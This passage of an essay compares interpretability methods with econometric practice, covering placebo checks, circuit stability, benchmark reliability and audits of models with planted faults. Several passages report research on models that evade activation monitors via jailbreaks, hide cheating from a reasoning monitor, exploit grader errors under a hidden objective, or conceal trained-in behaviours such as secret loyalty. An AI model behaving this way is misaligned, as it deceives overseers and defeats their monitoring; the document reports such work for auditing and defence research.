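A worst-case test searches for the inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree most. It estimates the largest error rather than the average, which suits safety better because attackers choose their prompts. A failure that affects one ordinary prompt in 10,000 may affect every prompt that an attacker sends after discovering it. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for jailbreaks that would also evade monitors of a model's activations. These jailbreaks still worked about 90% of the time, and they often cut the share of harmful answers that a probe caught from 100% to zero, a weakness that a test on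 ordinary jailbreaks would have missed.

The search has to be limited to realistic cases, or every explanation will fail on something irrelevant. The adversary in parameter decomposition has limits for this reason. Unlike the box formula for a linear model, a search in a large network can miss the worst input, so an auditor can't treat an unsuccessful search as a bound on the error.

### Whether further training changes the circuits

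A network's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can't adjust to an audit the way workers adjusted to inflation. But developers often keep training a model after someone has studied it, and the old explanation may then no longer apply.

A circuit found in one version of a model sometimes carries over to another. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that versions of a Llama model with extra training on other material kept track of objects in a story with largely the same circuit as the original, but more accurately. Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of the Pythia models and found that the method tended to stay the same while the attention heads carrying it out changed. An auditor's description of the method would still have been right, but a plan to disable a particular head might have disabled the wrong one.

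Training a model on a task it does badly may change its circuits more. When Xu Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematical tasks in 2025, the circuits kept most of their nodes, but many of the connections between them changed. These studies cover a few tasks in fairly small models, so nobody can yet predict which explanations will still hold after a given round of training.

The closest parallel to the Lucas critique arises when developers train a model against the signal they use to monitor it, which can make the signal uninformative, as happened with the Phillips curve once it was used as a target. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating on a task. After enough of this training the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer mentioned it. They monitored text rather than activations, but a probe could fail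 in the same way, because training against it rewards anything that lowers its reading, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

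## Checks against experiments and known answers

People usually discover that they have misread a parameter when another method gives a different answer. For vitamin C, that method was a randomised trial, and the printed coefficients contained no sign that its result would differ. Interpretability researchers can also build a network whose workings they already know and check whether their tools describe it correctly.

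### A job programme with a known effect

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and then tried to find them jobs. A lottery decided who got a place, so comparing the later earnings of winners and losers shows the programme's effect on earnings. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used this lottery to test the regressions that economists relied on when they had no lottery. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, review the test and reanalyse its data.

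LaLonde kept the people who had been trained but replaced those who had lost the lottery with people from two national surveys. He then adjusted for recorded differences such as age, education and race. If the adjustments had worked, the estimated effect of the training would have stayed the same.

With the lottery's losers as the comparison group, seven regressions all estimated the gain in 1978 earnings at around $886 for men and $851 for women. With comparison groups drawn from surveys, the estimates varied widely and many were large and negative, although their standard errors were modest. An official who had only the survey-based estimates might have closed a programme that worked. Tests of how well each regression fitted the data did little to identify which ones were near the right answer.

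The groups were very different. The trained men had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Only 17% of the trained men were married, compared with 71% and 87% of the men in the surveys. To estimate what the trained men would have earned without training, a regression had to extend a straight line far from most of the data.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba replied that better methods could succeed where LaLonde's had failed. They estimated a propensity score for each man, the probability that someone with his recorded characteristics would be in the trained group, and compared trained men only with survey men who had similar scores. They also used earnings from 1974, so they dropped men without that record. For the 185 trained men who remained, the lottery comparison showed a gain of $1,794, and Dehejia and Wahba's estimates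 came close to it.

Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods to the same men. "Similar men only" means that they also dropped men who had no good match in the other group. This changes even the estimate from the lottery, because it changes who is studied.

| Comparison group | Gain found by the lottery | Gain found by modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, everyone | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the lottery |
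| First survey, similar men only | $1,911 | All near the lottery |
| Second survey, everyone | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| Second survey, similar men only | $306 | All negative |

Dropping the unmatched men made the methods agree with each other, but their shared answer could still be wrong. With the second survey, they agreed on a loss, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the $306 gain estimated from the lottery. On LaLonde's original, larger group of men, the modern methods again gave similar answers, most of them negative.

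A correct average can also hide large errors. With the first survey, one method almost matched the lottery's average gain for the full sample, but its estimates for men with particular characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the lottery data.

Even without a lottery, a researcher could have found a warning by running a placebo test, which applies the same method to an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975, before the training. The estimated effect was close to zero when the lottery's losers were the comparison, but every method gave a large negative effect with either survey. (They had to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustments for this test, so the failure might only mean that those earnings are an important confounder.) The close match that encouraged Dehejia and Wahba was therefore probably partly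 luck, and Imbens and Xu call that combination of men and survey an apparent outlier.

Imbens and Xu also ran placebo tests on data on Massachusetts lottery players, which included six years of earnings from before each win, and the data passed easily. Passing makes unmeasured confounding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In 2000 the Nurses' Health Study, which follows a large group of American nurses, reported that women taking hormones after the menopause had a risk of a major coronary event 0.61 times that of women who had never taken them (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Its researchers stopped the trial early, in 2002. The final hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), and in the first year it was 1.81.

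In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues showed that much of the gap arose because the two studies compared different groups of women. The trial compared women who started hormones with women who didn't, while the earlier analysis compared women who were already taking them with women who never had. The earlier analysis could therefore miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting. Confounding had been the obvious explanation for the gap, because women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off.

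An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose 10,000 women start taking hormones and 10,000 don't, and 1,000 women in each group have weak hearts. Without hormones, 10% of the women with weak hearts and 1% of the others have a heart attack each year. In the first year, hormones triple the risk for women with weak hearts. After that, they have no effect.

| | Heart attacks in year 1 | Women still free of one | Heart attacks in year 2 |
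|---|---|---|---|
| Started hormones | 390 | 9,610 | 159 (1.7%) |
| Did not start | 190 | 9,810 | 179 (1.8%) |

A study that recruited women at the start of the second year would find about a 9% lower risk among those on hormones, because many of the most vulnerable users had already had their heart attacks.

Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a series of trials. At each stage they compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who hadn't, and kept each woman in her original group whatever she did later. The hazard ratio was now 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up. They attributed most of the remaining difference from the trial to length of follow-up and time since menopause.

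They got these results without collecting any new data, which is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on observational data. But they already knew the trial's result when they chose the new analysis, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had published their estimates first.

### Many regressions from one dataset

Economists had worried about this kind of freedom for decades. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer complained that researchers fitted many regressions and published the few they liked, a practice called specification search. If someone runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers who see only the significant results can't tell how many tests were run.

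Leamer's example was the death penalty. A standard regression on data from American states suggested that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. He then took five sets of beliefs about which variables had to be in the model and worked out the range of estimates each could produce. One set gave estimates from 0.9 to 22.6 murders prevented, but the range for each of the other four included both murders prevented and murders caused. The standard error of 7 covered sampling error but not this uncertainty about which variables to include.

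Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues measured the effect of such choices in 2018. They gave 29 teams of analysts the same data on football players and referees, and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation in results.

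None of these teams had an obvious reason to prefer one answer, so dishonesty isn't needed to explain the spread in their results. Some of the spread comes from estimating different things rather than from error, because a team that held a player's position fixed was measuring a different effect from a team that didn't, as with the two coefficients on tutoring. Nobody knows the right answer, so the study shows how much analysts disagree but not which of them are wrong. LaLonde's test is rarer and more valuable because the lottery provided a right answer to check the other estimates against.

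### The dead salmon and the random network

Different groups of brain researchers have also reached different results from the same images. A memorable warning came in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The team had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

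*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs the same kind of check, and sorts the ways an explanation can fail into four types:

- **Estimation error.** The explanation changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for it.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
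- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the 85 circuits for XOR.
- **Mismatch between estimand and claim.** For example, a researcher shows that a concept can be read from a network's activations, then writes that the network computes it.

The regressions also have all four problems. The hormone therapy case was largely a mismatch, because people read a number about women already taking hormones as the effect of starting them.

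To look for dead salmon in a network, a researcher gives many copies of it random weights, applies the same method to each copy and compares the scores. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks are enough to get p below 0.05, if none of them does as well.

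*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes. Probes trained on BERT, an early language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer. But they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from the random ones. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and survives being multiplied by random numbers. The comparison with random networks therefore shows how much the trained network has added.

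Some results pass the test. Probes on Pythia 160M could predict the latitude and longitude of named places with an R² of about 0.45 before the network had done any processing. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the end, while probes on the later trained layers scored clearly higher than 0.38.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, they took 100 features, had a language model describe each one, and tested whether the description could be used to identify the words that activated the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

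The features themselves differed, however. In the random networks, most were active on only one or a few words, in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The SAEs may have described the random networks quite accurately, since a random network mostly passes on information about individual words. A good average description score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

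The check works like a placebo test, because the researcher applies a method where there is known to be nothing to find. It also takes little effort. Economists can shuffle their data for a similar purpose, but they can't make 100 copies of an economy and remove what people have learned from each. Still, the check is only a minimum requirement, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. An explanation of the trained network can score better than those found for every random network and still be wrong.

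### Circuits from resampled prompts

Silberzahn needed 29 teams to learn how much results depended on the analyst. For circuits, one team can vary the data and settings itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this for three standard tasks in three small language models.

They varied the data with a bootstrap. From a set of prompts they drew a new set of the same size at random, allowing repeats, then ran the whole circuit search again, 100 times in all. They measured the similarity of two circuits by their Jaccard index:

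connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The average in the study was 0.56, so a typical pair of circuits overlapped about this much, even though the network hadn't changed and the prompts came from the same pool. When the researchers generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones, the average was about 0.8.

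Part of the instability is in the network. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every connection on individual prompts. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. Most circuit searches use a fast approximation because measuring these effects exactly takes too long. With the approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect.

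The search settings also affected which connections ended up in the circuit. The researchers tried seven versions of the search on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using a task about choosing a later year. Six of the seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, but one of those six had an index of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. An auditor who checked only the error rate would have had no reason to suspect that another version of the search would select almost entirely different connections.

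Méloux and colleagues suggest an average index of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their evidence comes from one family of search methods, and the index treats every connection as equally important, so circuits could share a stable core even if their other connections keep changing. Some of the circuits were also tiny. Two six-connection circuits that share five connections fall below the minimum, with an index of 5/7, or 0.71.

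### Scores that don't measure quality

Researchers use benchmark scores to choose between SAE designs, so they need to know whether the scores are right. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six scores from SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE benchmarks.

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On one version of the Targeted Probe Perturbation score, the average was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for one run of each to reliably tell them apart. The best score, which tests SAE features on 113 classification datasets, averaged 0.800 and needed a difference of only 0.008.

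Repeatable scores can still be wrong, so Chanin also tracked the scores while SAEs were training. At one setting, Targeted Probe Perturbation and another score, Spurious Correlation Removal, both fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin then used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how many features an SAE had found. At some settings, SAEs that had recovered the features better scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal. He recommends that researchers drop both scores.

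The others did poorly on close comparisons. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those just measured reconstruction error. On several of the rest, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have published a result that depended mostly on the seed.

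The score for automatic descriptions varied very little from run to run in Chanin's test. But Heap and colleagues found that this kind of score was about as high for random networks as for trained ones. Similarly, the coefficient of −0.6 on tutoring could have a tiny standard error and still have the wrong sign.

### Networks with planted answers

Interpretability's closest equivalent to LaLonde's lottery is a network trained to use a known circuit. Aaron Mueller and colleagues included a small model of this kind in their 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, so they could count how many of the right connections each search method found. For ordinary models, they tested whether methods could locate a specific intermediate step, such as the carried digit in an addition. Methods trained on examples of the step did best, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons.

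Safety researchers plant faults in models to test whether investigators can find them. In March 2025, Anthropic described a model it had trained to exploit errors in the system that graded the model's answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the successful teams had both its weights and its training data. They found the objective partly by searching the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much access to the weights helped.

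Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test on 56 versions of a Llama model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
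|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers that the agent began and the model finished | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write a variety of prompts, and none of them used the network's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. The rate hardly changed for models that had learned from example conversations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

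Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't separate the useful output from the noise or turn that output into a guess. People had similar difficulty with the apartment model's coefficients.

The agent in AuditBench was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger investigator might have learned more from the internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used stronger investigators from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and also studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

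The investigator saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that read activations, including SAEs. All three had helped in earlier audits of planted faults, but none improved the predictions here. The tools changed some predictions, but misleading evidence cancelled out the gains. Their output usually included references to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never an explicit statement that one caused the other. For one tool, such a statement appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the change altered the behaviour.

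Karvonen and colleagues allowed investigators only to read activations, because an investigator who could change them might have just run the experiment. Their result therefore isn't evidence against patching or steering. It suggests that success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault with brief, narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces.

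### What access to internals added

The newest comparisons show little or no advantage from reading activations over asking good questions when the goal is to *find* faults. Questioning can also work very well. In November 2026, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* reported a blinded test on 32 medical models, in which a language model that could see only their predictions found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. The language model also reported many problems that failed a check against the medical model, so someone would have had to sort the real faults from the false ones. The unexpected relationships it pointed out held in later patients no more often than those from a simple regression scan.

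Internals have a clearer advantage for *removing* a fault that someone has already found. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes three objectives planted in each of two models, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers found SAE features that were 5 to 22 times as active when a model was pursuing its objective. The behaviour appeared in every test answer before they suppressed these features and in none afterwards, with no effect on the control prompts. But the researchers already knew the objectives, and they trained a separate SAE for each one on text in which the model was pursuing it.

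Even a perfect score on planted faults would support only a weak guarantee. An auditor with a 19% chance of missing each behaviour would have a 5% chance of finding all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours, since 0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05. Finding all 14 would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 19%. Counting all 56 models would lower this bound to about 5%, but they are four versions of the same 14 behaviours. The bound also assumes that the planted behaviours are a random sample of the faults that matter, whereas researchers chose them partly because they knew how to plant them. The title of a January 2026 article on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is suitably limited to the claim that auditing can catch "an overt saboteur".

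### A rule for stating assumptions

All of these checks need a clear claim to test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that interpretability researchers adopt a convention from econometrics. Under this convention, an author who makes a causal claim should say so in the abstract and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should include a numbered list of the assumptions. The author should also test each core assumption, show how much the result would change if it were wrong, or say what finding would count against it.

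For activation patching, the list might include the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a pathway the network normally leaves unused. This assumption was false in the network with h₁, h₂ and h₃, where the patch changed the output through a unit that was always zero without the patch. The patch's success was no evidence that it had avoided such a pathway, which is what Lin and Liu mean by "validation is not identification".

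They checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed some assumptions. They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders, and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers seemed to offer a score, such as faithfulness, instead of an argument for the causal claim.

The result for the 30 papers is much weaker than it sounds. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, which usually wouldn't show whether the main text had such a section. They also disagreed a lot about how much the authors had disclosed, giving the same code to only 57% of papers. Chance alone would have produced about 42%, judging by the reported κ of 0.26 (κ is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible). When another person recoded the papers, κ was only 0.08. The main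 texts of the ten papers are better evidence, but a single coder read them, and Lin and Liu had chosen the papers deliberately. Lin and Liu acknowledge all of this and say that their argument doesn't depend on how common the omission is. The finding is probably right, since such sections seem to be rare, but nobody has counted them properly.

### Whether the convention worked in economics

Lin and Liu assume that the convention has served economics well, but they don't measure its effect. LaLonde's data give their view some support. Once economists had stated the assumption of no unmeasured confounding separately from the choice of formula, they could design a placebo test for it, and the test correctly indicated a problem. But stating the assumption didn't make it true, and for years many researchers took the close match in Dehejia and Wahba's data as evidence that the new methods worked.

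Broader evidence is less favourable. In 2020 Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined more than 21,000 statistical tests from 25 leading economics journals for signs that researchers had searched for significant results. The signs were strongest in studies that used instrumental variables. This method relies on a variable that changes the treatment and is assumed to affect the outcome only through the treatment, an assumption that researchers routinely state and defend. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that the problem was improving over time. In the same decades, economists also began to share data and use better research designs, so it would be hard to credit any improvement solely to the convention of stating and defending assumptions.

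A later study by Brodeur and colleagues suggests that the rule might be more effective if it required a complete plan of the analysis. They compared almost 16,000 tests from randomised trials in economics. Trials with such a plan showed significantly less sign that researchers had searched for significant results, but trials that researchers had only registered in advance looked no better than the rest.

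A list of assumptions that researchers write after seeing their results resembles the bare registration. Lin and Liu's requirement that researchers say what would count against an assumption is closer to a plan, particularly if they say it before running the experiment. Interpretability researchers can do this more easily than economists, because they can generate new prompts and rerun the network on them in minutes. The team that studied the bracket circuit did something similar when it predicted the network's failures before checking for them.
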